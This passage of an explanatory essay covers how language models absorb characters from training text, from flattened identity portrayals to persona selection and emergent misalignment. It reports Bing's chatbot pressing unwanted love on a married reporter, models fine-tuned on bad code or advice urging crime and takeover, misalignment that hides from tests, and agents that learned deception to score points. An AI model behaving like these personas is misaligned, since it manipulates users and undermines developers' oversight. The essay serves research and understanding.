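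The problem gets worse when a model has to answer as a member of a particular group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, tested this with 3,200 people, four models and 16 identities, such as Black woman, baby boomer and person with impaired vision. The questions ranged from what it is like to have that identity in America to opinions on immigration and healthcare. For each group, they collected answers from members and from outsiders imagining what a member would write, then measured which set the models' answers resembled more.

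For some groups, the models' answers were more like the outsiders'. On the question about life in America, the researchers applied six measures of similarity to each of four models, making 24 comparisons for each group. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On political questions, the effect mostly disappeared for White people but remained for the other two groups. Identity made little difference to anyone's answers about whether a message was offensive, so there was little difference for the models to misrepresent.

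When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it came close to caricature, mentioning "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border." Blind people form opinions about immigration for the same sorts of reasons as anybody else, but the model based the opinion on blindness. Other answers caricatured how people speak. When playing a Black woman, GPT-4 opened with phrases like "Hey girl!" and "Oh, honey," while it opened with "Hey buddy" when playing a White man.

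Wang and colleagues attribute the outsiders' perspective to how people write. Authors seldom state their own identity, so a text that mentions an identity may well be by someone who doesn't share it. White Americans, for instance, rarely mention that they are White, and others have more reason to describe them that way. The researchers tested this by replacing labels such as "Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre, because online text is more often linked to its author's name than to a group. The answers for Black men and women usually moved closer to what members of the group had written, though not all the way. A model can evidently learn a more accurate picture of a group and still produce a caricature when the prompt contains a label.

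Novelists may add to the problem, since they also describe groups they don't belong to. But the explanation applies equally well to journalism and online arguments, and the experiment provides no evidence that fiction in particular is responsible.

The models' answers were also too uniform, varying less than the human answers for nearly every group and on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted each set of 100 answers into five categories, those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically fell into only three. The models tended to describe non-binary life as a uniform struggle over ignored pronouns, whereas one human participant, who uses both "he" and "they," called the matter "a bit complicated."

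Raising the temperature, a setting that adds randomness to the choice of words, did not restore the missing variety. By the time GPT-4's wording was as varied as people's, it was writing nonsense, and its answers still varied less in meaning than people's did. In three of the four models, giving the model invented personal details, such as a cat named George and a fondness for chicken and rice, produced a wider range of answers than giving it a race or gender.

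Wang and colleagues blame this uniformity on the pretraining loss, which they say rewards the more likely answer. That explanation is doubtful as it stands because, as with the written cases of persistence, a model's loss is lowest when its probabilities match the proportions in the text. Pretraining therefore penalises a model for leaving out the views of a minority within a group, as long as those views are in the text and the model has the capacity to learn them.

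Post-training is a more plausible cause, since it often teaches a model to give the kind of answer that judges like best. The two GPT models gave especially uniform answers, and Wang and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's post-training is the reason. They also tested Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, whose makers had removed moralising answers from its training examples, and its answers were still less varied than people's. This is evidence that moral training isn't the whole explanation. Post-training in general could still be a cause, because that model was itself post-trained on example answers. Public writing about a group may also be less varied than the group, in which case even a perfect base model would be too uniform.

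An older study comes closer to the training text. Choenni, Shutova and van Rooij (2021), in *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious*, collected about 2,000 stereotypes from the way search engines complete questions such as "Why are Asian parents so." They then had models fill in the last word. To avoid counting words that fit any group, they scored each word by how much the group's name raised its probability:

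$$\text{typicality} = \log\frac{p(\text{strict}\mid\text{Why are parents so \_\_\_?})}{p(\text{strict}\mid\text{Why are (hidden group) so \_\_\_?})}$$

A score above zero means that the model links strictness with parents more than with people in general. The models reproduced the search engines' stereotypes to a broadly similar extent. Multilingual models recalled relatively few stereotypes about age, gender and politics. BERT was trained on Wikipedia and BookCorpus, which contains novels, while its multilingual version was trained on Wikipedia alone. The missing novels may not be the reason for the difference, since another multilingual model, trained on web text, had similar results. Choenni and colleagues suggest that the languages interfered with one another, or that stereotypes from different cultures partly cancelled out.

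Researchers trained models further on news, and the stereotypes changed quickly. A stereotype found in a finished model may therefore come from its last few weeks of training and reflect little of the novels it was first trained on.

### Love stories by people and by models

Models differ most clearly from human writers when they write about love, and the difference runs in the opposite direction from the Wattpad stereotypes. *Experimental narratives* (Beguš, 2023) asked people and models to continue one of two short openings in which a human creates an artificial human, and either the creator or another human falls in love with it. Both are versions of the myth of Pygmalion, the sculptor who fell in love with his statue. Online workers wrote 250 stories in June 2019, before they could have used a chatbot to write them. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote 40 each in March 2023.

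Same-sex love interests appeared in 7.3% of the human stories and 25% of GPT-4's (10 of 40). GPT-3.5 wrote none, though it often gave its characters no gender. GPT-4 made the creator a woman in just over half of its stories (21 of 40), compared with about 10% of the human ones.

Forty stories is a small sample. A standard calculation puts GPT-4's underlying rate between about 14% and 40%, but it assumes the stories were independent, and one reused the characters from the story before it. Eight of the ten same-sex relationships also came from the opening with a separate lover. GPT-4's rate probably does differ from the rate in the human stories, but this sample doesn't establish "a quarter" as a fixed property of the model.

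Beguš infers that OpenAI had given GPT-4 extra training to make it more egalitarian. She told Jason Pohl of UC Berkeley that the choices technologists make in aligning a model with chosen values can override the values in its training data. Her inference is reasonable, because same-sex couples are very rare in the literary versions of the myth and uncommon in the workers' stories, and a model that merely imitated either probably wouldn't produce them a quarter of the time. But Beguš did not test GPT-4 before its post-training, and GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in more than its values. Some of the same-sex couples may also come from fan fiction or other sources with more same-sex romance than the literary canon.

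Whether a quarter is an error depends on what the stories are for. It is too high as a forecast of what American online workers would have written in 2019. It would probably also be too high as an estimate of how many couples are of the same sex, but short stories aren't meant to be estimates. Some readers will welcome the change as a correction to centuries of stories about brilliant men and their beautiful creations, and others will dislike it. They disagree about a norm, so a larger sample wouldn't settle the question. Either way, if Beguš is right about the cause, post-training made the model overshoot the human figure.

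The change was also uneven. The models' stories mentioned the intelligence of artificial men and artificial women 21 times each, but mentioned beauty 19 times for the women and three times for the men. The larger number of women doesn't fully explain that gap. The models gave women better jobs but still put more emphasis on their beauty. If post-training caused the change, it affected the features a developer would think to check more than the subtler patterns of description.

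The models' stories were also more cheerful than the human ones. Loneliness appeared in 25 of the human stories and grief in 11, and some included violence. In the models' stories, love affairs seldom failed, and the ending was usually a moral such as "love knows no boundaries." The cheerfulness could have come from post-training, which may have taught the models to avoid distressing material, or from romance novels, which also end happily. When Beguš repeated the test in 2024 with Meta's Llama 3, the stories were almost indistinguishable from GPT-4's. The similarity suggests a common cause, but it could be either of these, because the two companies probably used much of the same text and similar post-training methods. GPT-4's stories had become a little less formulaic by then, and OpenAI has since replaced the model several times.

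### Finding where an error comes from

All of these studies tested models after some kind of training had already mixed the possible causes. Separating them would require at least four versions of one model, trained with and without novels and each tested before and after the same post-training. The invented figures below show each version's estimate of how often persistence succeeds after a romantic refusal. The true rate is 20%, as in the earlier example.

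| Training text | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| With novels | 50% | 12% |
| Without novels | 35% | 10% |

In this example, the estimate from the base model trained with novels is 30 points too high. Leaving out the novels lowers it by 15 points, so they account for half of the error and the rest of the text accounts for the other half. Post-training then lowers the estimates of both versions below the true figure. Someone who tested only the finished assistant would find that it underestimates persistent suitors' chances, and might blame tragic novels even though the novels had raised the estimate.

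The developer might be happy with 12%. An assistant that underestimates a suitor's chances will discourage a few people who would have succeeded, while one that overestimates them will send many more back to someone who wants to be left alone. The underestimate is still a mistake about people, and it could do harm elsewhere, for example if the assistant also treated any second invitation to dinner as harassment.

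Talkie already provides part of this design. It is available as both a base model and a chat model, so researchers can measure what post-training changed. It also has a modern counterpart with the same architecture, trained with the same amount of computation, so they can compare what the models learn about jealousy or duty from old and new text before any post-training. The design still lacks a version of either model trained without fiction.

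## How a character learned from text becomes the model's own conduct

A model that overestimates how often persistence wins people over may give bad advice and may also become persistent itself. In February 2023, a chatbot that Microsoft had just added to its search engine, Bing, told a married reporter that it loved him and kept returning to the subject however often he tried to change it.

### Bing's chatbot and Kevin Roose

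The reporter was Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times. He described the conversation on a podcast a week later, and The Ringer (2023) published an extract. Microsoft had given journalists and other testers early access to the chatbot, and Roose had seen screenshots of people trying to find out what it would say. On the evening of Valentine's Day, he began by asking which abilities it wished it had. Then he brought up Carl Jung's idea of the shadow self, the part of a person that holds repressed desires, and asked about the chatbot's own. It replied with a monologue about the destructive things its shadow self would do. Over two hours and about 10,000 words, it mentioned stealing nuclear secrets and releasing a deadly virus.

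It also confided to him that its real name was Sydney. Roose says it spent the last third of the conversation declaring its love for him in an "obsessive and stalkery" way. *Microsoft's ChatGPT-powered Bing is becoming a pushy pick-up artist* (Pringle, 2023) quotes much of it. When Roose pointed out that he was married, the chatbot replied, "You're married, but you're not in love." He said he was happily married, and it told him that he and his wife had just had a "boring Valentine's Day." It had no way of knowing this, and Roose had made his wife's favourite meal. He asked whether it was love-bombing him, which means overwhelming someone with affection in order to manipulate them, and it denied this. He eventually gave up and closed the chat.

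Another tester asked the chatbot where the second *Avatar* film was showing, and it insisted that the year was still 2022. When the tester corrected it, the chatbot demanded an apology and added, "I have been a good Bing."

Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week of testing, reported that 71% of ratings for the chatbot's answers were positive, but acknowledged that sessions of 15 or more questions could lead to repetitive answers or an unintended tone. Microsoft explained that a very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes reflected the tone of the user's questions. A follow-up post, also titled *The new Bing & Edge*, limited users to five exchanges per session and 50 per day. Roose noticed that the chatbot had also become reluctant to discuss its feelings or its rules.

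### Possible causes

The conversation followed two well-known plots: a machine wants to escape its makers and become human, and a rejected lover tells a married man that his wife doesn't love him. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) mentions the love triangle and the rogue AI as familiar plots that a chatbot may begin to act out. In 2016, a TeleRead commenter joked that romance novels would lead Google's AI into a love triangle, which was surprisingly close to what happened in this conversation.

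Still, the resemblance is weak evidence that fiction was the cause, because almost any outburst will resemble something in a training set drawn from much of the internet. Pringle quotes Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, who says the training text could include all of Reddit and a large part of social media. Real people also write there about loving someone who is married. The quarrel about the date reads more like a forum argument than a scene from a novel.

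There is better evidence that the length and direction of the conversation mattered. Microsoft linked the strange behaviour to long sessions, and the declarations of love came late in a long one. Roose had also asked for dark secrets, so the monologue about the shadow self is easy to explain as a reflection of his tone. His tone explains the declarations of love less well, because he showed the chatbot no affection and kept trying to change the subject. The limit of five exchanges can't show whether length mattered, because Microsoft changed how the chatbot talked about itself at around the same time, and an improvement could have come from either change.

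The remaining possible explanation is weak post-training. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, argued for it in a comment on *Bing chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned*, a post on the forum LessWrong. To explain why Sydney was so different from ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released a few months earlier, he guessed that Microsoft had trained a newer OpenAI model in a hurry on sample dialogues, without the stage in which a developer rewards answers that human judges prefer. Willison, in *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT*, called this speculation, though it matched some of his own suspicions.

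Branwen later wrote that his guess had been confirmed. He also quoted a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing the model into its products without more training. This makes his explanation plausible, but ChatGPT ran on a different model, so the contrast between the two chatbots doesn't isolate the effect of post-training. Mikhail Parakhin, whom Branwen identifies as a member of the Bing team, wrote that Sydney had run in several markets for a year without any such complaints, but Mollman (2023) reported in Fortune that it had rattled users before the launch. Parakhin says the first version of Sydney used a different model, so if Mollman is right, skipping a stage of training on OpenAI's model can't fully explain Sydney's behavior.

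Branwen also raises the possibility that the sample dialogues came from Microsoft's years of work on chatbots, including Xiaoice, which was popular with young people in China for casual chat. If so, Sydney may have learned some of its manner from chatbot conversations during post-training and less of it from novels.

All of these causes may have acted together. The model could have learned the character of the rejected lover from stories, two hours of odd questions could have brought that character out, and better post-training might have kept it from appearing.

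### The role-play account

Shanahan and colleagues explain how this could happen without assuming that the chatbot was in love or had any hidden purpose. They start with a base model. A program picks one of the likely next words, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the result.

To make a chatbot from this, a developer places hidden text before the user's first message. This text introduces a conversation, describes the assistant, and usually includes a short sample dialogue formatted like a play script. The program adds the user's message as the next line and has the model write the assistant's reply. If the hidden text describes a friendly, knowledgeable assistant, the most likely continuation is what such an assistant would say.

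The script grows with every exchange, so its fixed opening makes up less and less of the evidence about who is speaking. After an hour of questions about secret desires, the text no longer looks much like a help-desk transcript, and a different character may fit it better. Shanahan and colleagues say that users can cause this change deliberately or by accident. The available characters come from the novels, screenplays, interviews and news reports in the training text.

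In this account, the model infers what kind of text it has been given and which character is speaking, then continues as that character. This inference is a change in probabilities, and the model doesn't have to settle on one answer. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A person thinks of an object at the start and sticks to it, but a chatbot may not have chosen one. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. Several characters may likewise be possible at once, with some more probable than others.

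They therefore reject the idea that Sydney's threats and declarations exposed the model's true self. A base model has no authentic voice to uncover. But they concede that the difference between acting a part and meaning it matters less once the act affects the world. For example, a lonely user who receives a possessive message every night is no safer if the sender is only a character.

Their paper is mainly about base models. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extends the account to finished assistants such as Anthropic's Claude. Marks and colleagues propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly talk to. They think it is reasonable to speak of the Assistant's beliefs and wishes, as we do with a character in a novel, even if it would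 be a mistake to attribute them to the network that produces it.

Some odd behaviour looks like a leftover from other characters. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. In another test, researchers wrote the beginning of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning and stopped just after the words "my secret goal of." The model continued with making paperclips, a goal that features in many stories about an AI taking over the world. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training rewarded this goal. However, the researchers' text had already implied a secret goal, so the result shows which character the model produces when prompted for a villain, not how often it produces one unprompted.

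### How a few messages can change the character

The role-play account can be written as a weighted sum:

$$P(w\mid c)=\sum_k P(k\mid c)\,P(w\mid c,k)$$

Here *c* is the conversation so far, *w* is a possible next word, and *k* is a kind of text, such as a romance or a help-desk transcript. In each term of the sum, the first factor is the weight of that kind of text given the conversation, and the second is the probability of the word if the text is of that kind. *R$^2$A* (2026) gives a closely related formula for whole sequences of behaviour, with personas in place of kinds of text. It calls the two factors persona selection and persona realisation, and notes that a model need not contain a separate part for each.

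Suppose there are only two kinds of text, romance and everything else, and that romance starts with a weight of 1%. Suppose also that each message from the user is five times as likely to occur in a romance as elsewhere. The odds in favour of romance start at 1 to 99, and each message multiplies them by five. After three messages they are

$$\frac{1}{99}\times 5\times 5\times 5=\frac{125}{99}$$

The weight of romance is now 125 out of 224, or 56%. If "love" has a 20% chance of being the next word in a romance and a 0.1% chance elsewhere, its overall probability has risen from about 0.3% to about 11%.

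A developer may try to prevent this by making romance a hundred times less likely at the start. The table shows what that would achieve.

| Messages | Weight of romance, starting at 1% | Starting at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 5% | 0.05% |
| 2 | 20% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 56% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 86% | 6% |
| 5 | 97% | 24% |
| 6 | 99% | 61% |

The hundredfold reduction delays the change by only about three messages. The second chatbot would appear almost perfectly safe in a test of one or two questions, but by the sixth message it would more likely than not be writing a romance. Testers therefore need to examine long conversations as well as single answers.

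The numbers are invented, and the multiplication assumes that once we know the kind of text, one message gives no information about the next. In real conversations it does. A user who mentions a broken heart will probably mention it again, in a romance or anywhere else, so the second mention is weaker evidence than the first. If the three messages favoured romance by 5, 2 and 1.5 to one, the weight on romance would reach only 13%.

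The chatbot's replies can have the opposite effect. Each reply becomes part of the text, so one affectionate reply makes another more likely, even if the user has said nothing affectionate. The example omits this effect because it counts only the user's messages.

Roose's refusals may also have failed to help. Under the formula, a message counts against romance only if it is less likely in a romance than elsewhere, and "I'm happily married" is an ordinary thing for a character in a love triangle to say to an unwanted admirer. Once the conversation resembled that scene, his objections may have fitted it well, and the admirer in such a story rarely responds by politely changing the subject. This is a guess about Sydney, based on how romances treat persistence.

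### What post-training changes

Post-training can lower the starting weight of unwanted characters and change how much each message counts as evidence. If each message favoured romance by only two to one, three messages would raise romance's weight from 1% to about 7%. Post-training can also change what the model writes in a given kind of text, so that an assistant writes a jealous speech for a character in a requested story but never addresses one to the user. And it can develop a character that was rare in the pretraining text, such as an assistant that stays kind when a user insults it for an hour.

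Researchers can look inside a model to examine how much remains of the characters it learned from text. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, and certain directions in them correspond to traits such as malice or flattery. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) located such directions in a base model at various points during its training. Directions from early in pretraining still affected the finished assistant. The paper concludes that "Pretraining sets the persona; post-training only tunes its volume," and that most of the reduction in volume occurs when a developer trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers.

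That conclusion is a little too strong. The experiment shows that a direction for a trait exists early and still works later. Post-training could still add something new, because a search that starts with directions from pretraining can only find what began there. Marks and colleagues raise a similar worry about their own evidence. Features that a model learned from ordinary text may be easier for researchers to interpret, and so to find, than features it acquired in post-training.

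*Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that researchers could read emotional content from the activations of base models as accurately as from those of post-trained ones, and presents this as direct support for the persona selection model. The finding suggests that the ability to represent feelings comes from pretraining. But a model needs that ability both to understand a sad letter and to write one, so the finding is only weak evidence about which character the model will adopt when it replies.

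A 2025 study by Lu and colleagues, which Marks and colleagues summarise, is more relevant to Roose's evening. It identified a direction in the activations that separates the Assistant from other characters. The same direction was present in the base models, where it seemed to represent helpful, professional people. Emotional conversations could move a model along this direction, away from the Assistant, and its behaviour then became less like an assistant's. So the course of a conversation can still affect a model's behaviour after post-training, at least in the models they tested.

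*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona by values that stay the same while behaviour varies with the situation, as when someone writes formally at work and casually to friends. An assistant that turns possessive during an emotional conversation may have slipped into another character, or it may have been one character throughout, with a possessive side that easier conversations never brought out. The second explanation would be possible under a hypothesis the paper describes, in which post-training assembles the assistant from fragments of many people's writing and the assistant inherits whatever values the fragments contain. The conversation would look the same to a user in either case, but the difference matters to a developer because returning to the original character would not help if the possessiveness was part of it.

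### Emergent misalignment

Roose changed the chatbot's character for one conversation. Further training can change a model's character for every user, even when the training seems unrelated to character.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with computer code, each answered with code that had a security flaw. When they then asked the model about other subjects, some of its answers expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model is one that doesn't behave as its developers intend.

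Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice. They had a model write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each question, the model wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They trained separate copies of GPT-4o on each type of answer, then tested them on 44 unrelated prompts. A response counted as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

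In all eight fields, the copies trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned, and those trained on correct answers did not. When asked how to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. The results were much the same for a version of GPT-4o without safety training, so the effect doesn't depend on undoing that training.

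Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3-mini became misaligned even without examples to copy. The model wrote its own answers and received a higher score when they were wrong. This experiment, though not a direct test, suggests that the trained copies may not have simply imitated traces of malice in the wrong answers that a model had written on instruction. Because a score contains far less information than a written answer, they suggest that the training drew on something already present in the model. In its written reasoning, the misaligned o3-mini sometimes referred to playing a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT," whereas the original model often mentioned its role as ChatGPT.

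Marks and colleagues explain all this by asking what sort of character would give the answer in the training example. Someone who slips security flaws into a stranger's code is more likely than most people to be malicious, so the training raises the weight of malicious characters, who have views on many subjects besides code. Training changes the starting weights in the sum, which a conversation then shifts for as long as it lasts. The same reasoning explains why a model they cite, trained to use old-fashioned names for birds, went on to state that the United States has 38 states, as it did for a time in the 19th century.

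The explanation also predicts that training on insecure code won't make a model broadly misaligned if the user in each example explicitly asks for that code, because supplying it is then no longer a sign of malice. Researchers tested this with the same code, and the prediction was correct. Marks and colleagues compare the difference to that between praising a child for bullying and praising the child for playing a bully in a school play.

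By this reasoning, training on a novel about a jealous man should do limited damage to an assistant's conduct, because the jealousy belongs to a character and is weak evidence of how the assistant behaves. Training the assistant on jealous replies to users would be much riskier, even if the words were identical. But none of these experiments involved training on novels, and pretraining on thousands of them is very different from brief training on bad code.

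### Persona features

Wang and colleagues also looked for what had changed inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained the autoencoder on some of GPT-4o's pretraining text and compared the features before and after GPT-4o was trained on wrong answers.

Out of 2.1 million features, the researchers picked 1,000 that had become more active on the test prompts, then narrowed these to the ten with the strongest control over misalignment. Strengthening one of the ten made an ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made a misaligned copy behave better, so the features help cause the misalignment.

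To interpret a feature, the researchers read the passages from web pages and chat logs that activated it most. The most powerful of the ten was most active on speech by morally questionable characters. They named it the "toxic persona" and described its subject as "toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships." When they turned it up, GPT-4o sounded like a comically evil villain. Just by measuring how active it became, they could separate every misaligned copy they examined from every well-behaved one.

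Four of the other nine features have labels that mention fiction: sarcasm in fan fiction, conflict in fan fiction, general storytelling, and events that a narrator plays down. This is the closest link in these experiments between stories and how an assistant treats its users. When someone asks for advice, a model that has learned bad car maintenance draws partly on features that respond to fan fiction.

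A feature that responds strongly to fiction may have formed from many kinds of text, and the web pages the researchers read were not the text they had used to train the autoencoder. The labels are their interpretations of a handful of passages. Several of the ten features have more to do with sarcasm than with stories, including one for satirical bad advice and another for scathing reviews. Without a comparison model trained on no fiction, we can't tell whether removing the fan fiction would have prevented the misalignment or whether other features would have caused it anyway.

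Different training sets produced different patterns of bad behaviour, and none matched the pattern of any single feature, so the idea of one villain taking over is also too simple. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers, and the feature for sarcasm in fiction was more active in them. Models trained on insecure code talked more about control and privacy violations. In a separate experiment, a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems scored 0% on the main test of misalignment but had become more deceptive.

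### How general and how lasting the effect is

A few bad examples did not always have a visible effect. When Wang and colleagues mixed wrong answers with correct ones, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers were wrong, but for code it took 75%. The toxic persona feature was already more active at 5%, when the models' answers still looked fine. A model had written most of the training sets to be wrong in a consistent way. Answers written by people led to broad misalignment only when the trained models were also slightly incoherent, or when the original model had been slightly misaligned.

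The damage seemed easy to repair. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 short steps. The share of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. The same amount of training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to programming, reduced it to 0.5%.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) gives a reason to distrust such low scores. It found that common remedies, such as diluting the insecure code with other examples, can hide the problem in ordinary conversation while certain contexts still bring it out. GPT-4o models trained on these mixtures gave more misaligned answers when the prompt contained something resembling the original coding task, like a code template. The test questions had little to do with programming; one began "I've had enough of my husband." The overall rate of misaligned answers rose with the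 proportion of insecure code, but for some questions it peaked at an intermediate proportion and then fell.

We would expect this from the weighted sum if the remedy lowers a bad character's starting weight, but not to zero. An assistant that no longer makes jealous remarks in a developer's tests may still make them in conversations like the ones it learned them from. For a companion chatbot, that could be an intimate late-night conversation, which a short test is unlikely to reproduce.

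Other experiments suggest that the effect is not limited to GPT-4o. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) trained two OpenAI models and two Qwen models on insecure code, and trained a second copy of each on secure code for comparison. The researchers asked each version eight open-ended questions, 30 times each. Training on insecure code lowered the alignment scores of all four models. The "collapse" in the title refers to an alternative to the persona account, in which a model may partly lose its ability to keep characters apart rather than choose a worse character. The two explanations can be tested separately, because a model that has become a consistent villain should give similar views from one question to the next, while a model that has partly lost this ability should be erratic.

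There is some support for each. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment spreads broadly but unevenly, so a model may answer one question maliciously and the next one well. This is some evidence against the idea of a single villain. However, the activations that a question produced before the narrow training helped predict how badly the model would answer it afterwards, so the unevenness was partly predictable, which suggests that tendencies from earlier training shape the result. The researchers also varied the training schedule, hoping to find a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example.

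The persona account has its own weakness, since it can explain almost any result. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 once said no, then yes, within a few lines. People and characters in books rarely do that. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray a consistent assistant and failed. They may be right, but if human-like behaviour supports the account and inhuman behaviour counts as a failed portrayal, it is hard to say what would refute it. The account's successful predictions, such as the one about requested insecure code, are therefore more persuasive than its explanations after the event.

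Marks and colleagues don't claim that characters explain everything an assistant does. They leave open whether the underlying network could have goals separate from those of any character it plays. In the LessWrong discussion of *The persona selection model*, one reader singled out the related question of whether models will remain so much like characters as developers devote more of their training to reinforcement learning. That kind of training rewards whatever works, whether or not anyone has written about a person who behaves that way. An assistant could then learn ways of holding a user's attention that appear nowhere in its pretraining text, and searching that text for bad examples would not find them.

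## When accurate insight is used to manipulate

A model corrected for every distortion described so far would accurately represent how often persistence works, what jealousy leads to, and how much the members of a group differ. It would also be more useful to manipulators, who do better with an accurate picture of their targets.

### Comfort and exploitation

A widow might tell a chatbot that evenings are the worst part of her day and that she has stopped ringing her sister for fear of being a burden. To comfort her, the chatbot has to recognise that she is lonely and only guessing at her sister's feelings. It might reply that her sister may well be hoping for a call. A chatbot designed to keep her talking could use the same insight to say, "Your sister has her own life, but I'm here every evening."

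Both replies depend on understanding her correctly, so text that teaches a model about grief will probably improve both. Fact-checking won't catch the possessive reply, because both parts of it are true.

One difference is that the comforting reply is meant to leave her less lonely even if she then closes the app, while the possessive reply is meant to keep her using it. But aims are hard to judge from a transcript, and a company may sincerely believe that more conversation is good for her.

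Honesty is a better test if it covers purposes as well as facts. The possessive reply would be much less persuasive if the chatbot added that it had mentioned her sister's busy life because the company earns more when she stays. The comforting reply would still comfort her if the chatbot fully explained why it gave it.

The difference is easiest to see when the widow refuses. If she says she is going to bed, a good companion says good night. A decent friend would try to keep someone talking if they had been writing about suicide and then said goodbye, but that exception depends on the person's safety and doesn't justify pleading with a widow who is tired.

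The overlap is also incomplete, because comforting someone well takes more knowledge than manipulating them. A comforter needs some idea of what will help the widow next month, while someone who only wants to keep her online for another ten minutes may need little more than a few general facts about curiosity and good manners.

### Deception that earns points

In 2023, Pan and colleagues released MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that uses interactive fiction to measure how an AI agent treats people while pursuing a goal. The agent reads each scene and picks one of several actions, earning points and achievements as it progresses. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the benchmark has 134 games with more than 572,000 scenes.

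Labels record whether each action is harmful. According to *Porting MACHIAVELLI to Inspect*, a 2026 post about re-running the benchmark, a language model wrote the labels, and they agreed well with labels written by people. Deception covers any lie or misleading act, including white lies. Manipulation means controlling or coercing others for personal gain, such as by blackmail or bribery. Non-physical harm includes emotional bullying. Under these definitions, a kind lie to a dying man counts against an agent, but the possessive reply to the widow might not receive any label.

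The original study found that agents trained to maximise points behaved less ethically than agents that chose at random. Mujtaba and colleagues repeated the comparison on ten of the games. The table shows points as a percentage of those available. The other columns show harmful acts on a scale where the random agent's level is 100.

| Agent | Points | Deception | Manipulation | All violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
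| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 142 | 167 | 162 |
| Trained for points, with a penalty for harm | 27.7 | 98 | 105 | 106 |
| Language model | 12.8 | 107 | 100 | 104 |
| Language model asked to be good | 12.4 | 108 | 99 | 97 |

Training for points made the agent considerably more deceptive and manipulative, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone. Lowering the value of actions that a second model predicted to be harmful removed nearly all the extra violations and reduced the score by only two points, so the trade-off between scoring points and avoiding harm was mild. The language model, Llama 2 7B, is old and small and scored hardly more points than the random agent, so its results are weak evidence of how a capable model would balance scoring points against avoiding harm.

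The size of the trade-off also depends on the choice of games. Pan and colleagues reported results for 30 games that they selected because points and harm went together in them, and Mujtaba and colleagues drew their ten from those 30. Violation counts cover a whole playthrough, so an agent that survives longer has more chances to commit violations. The results also varied widely between games. For the agent trained on points, the standard deviation for manipulation was 185, which was larger than the average.

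Mujtaba and colleagues then tried to control the agents without retraining them. They trained a classifier to recognise each kind of harm and mixed its preferences with the agent's own:

$$\pi(a)=(1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{game}}(a)+\alpha\,P_{\text{label}}(a),\qquad P_{\text{label}}(a)\propto e^{\,s\,C(a)}$$

Here *C(a)* is the classifier's score for how deceptive an action is, and α sets the classifier's weight. The sign *s* is −1 to avoid deception and +1 to seek it.

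Suppose an agent can lie or tell the truth, and training it to score points has given it a 70% probability of lying. The classifier scores the lie at 2 and the truth at 0. With α at 0.8, the probability of lying falls to about 24% if *s* is −1 and rises to about 84% if *s* is +1. In the real games, with α also at 0.8, the agent's deception score was 71 when the researchers steered it away from deception and 159 when they steered it towards deception. They used the same classifier in both cases and changed only the sign of *s*.

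Steering an agent away from one harm can also encourage another. Agents that killed less tended to deceive and spy more, probably because lying is often the alternative to violence in the games. Similarly, a developer who removed only the most obvious abuse from a companion chatbot might end up with one that manipulates people more subtly.

Newer models have not made the benchmark obsolete. *Porting MACHIAVELLI to Inspect* tested several Claude models in 2026 and found that they were surprisingly often no better than random choice. Opus did significantly worse than random on vandalism, as did Sonnet on spying. These results are rough, since each model played each game at most once and Opus played only 24 of the 30. The models also saw only the current scene, without any history of the game.

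It is also unclear how well such scores predict an assistant's conduct. One of the games, *Undercover Agent*, calls for lying, and a model may deceive characters in a spy story but be honest with its users. More generally, an agent can learn to deceive people simply because deception earns points.

### How AI out-persuaded debating champions

Experiments with real people give a better idea of how much influence a model can have. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and two other universities released the preprint in June 2026 and have since revised it.

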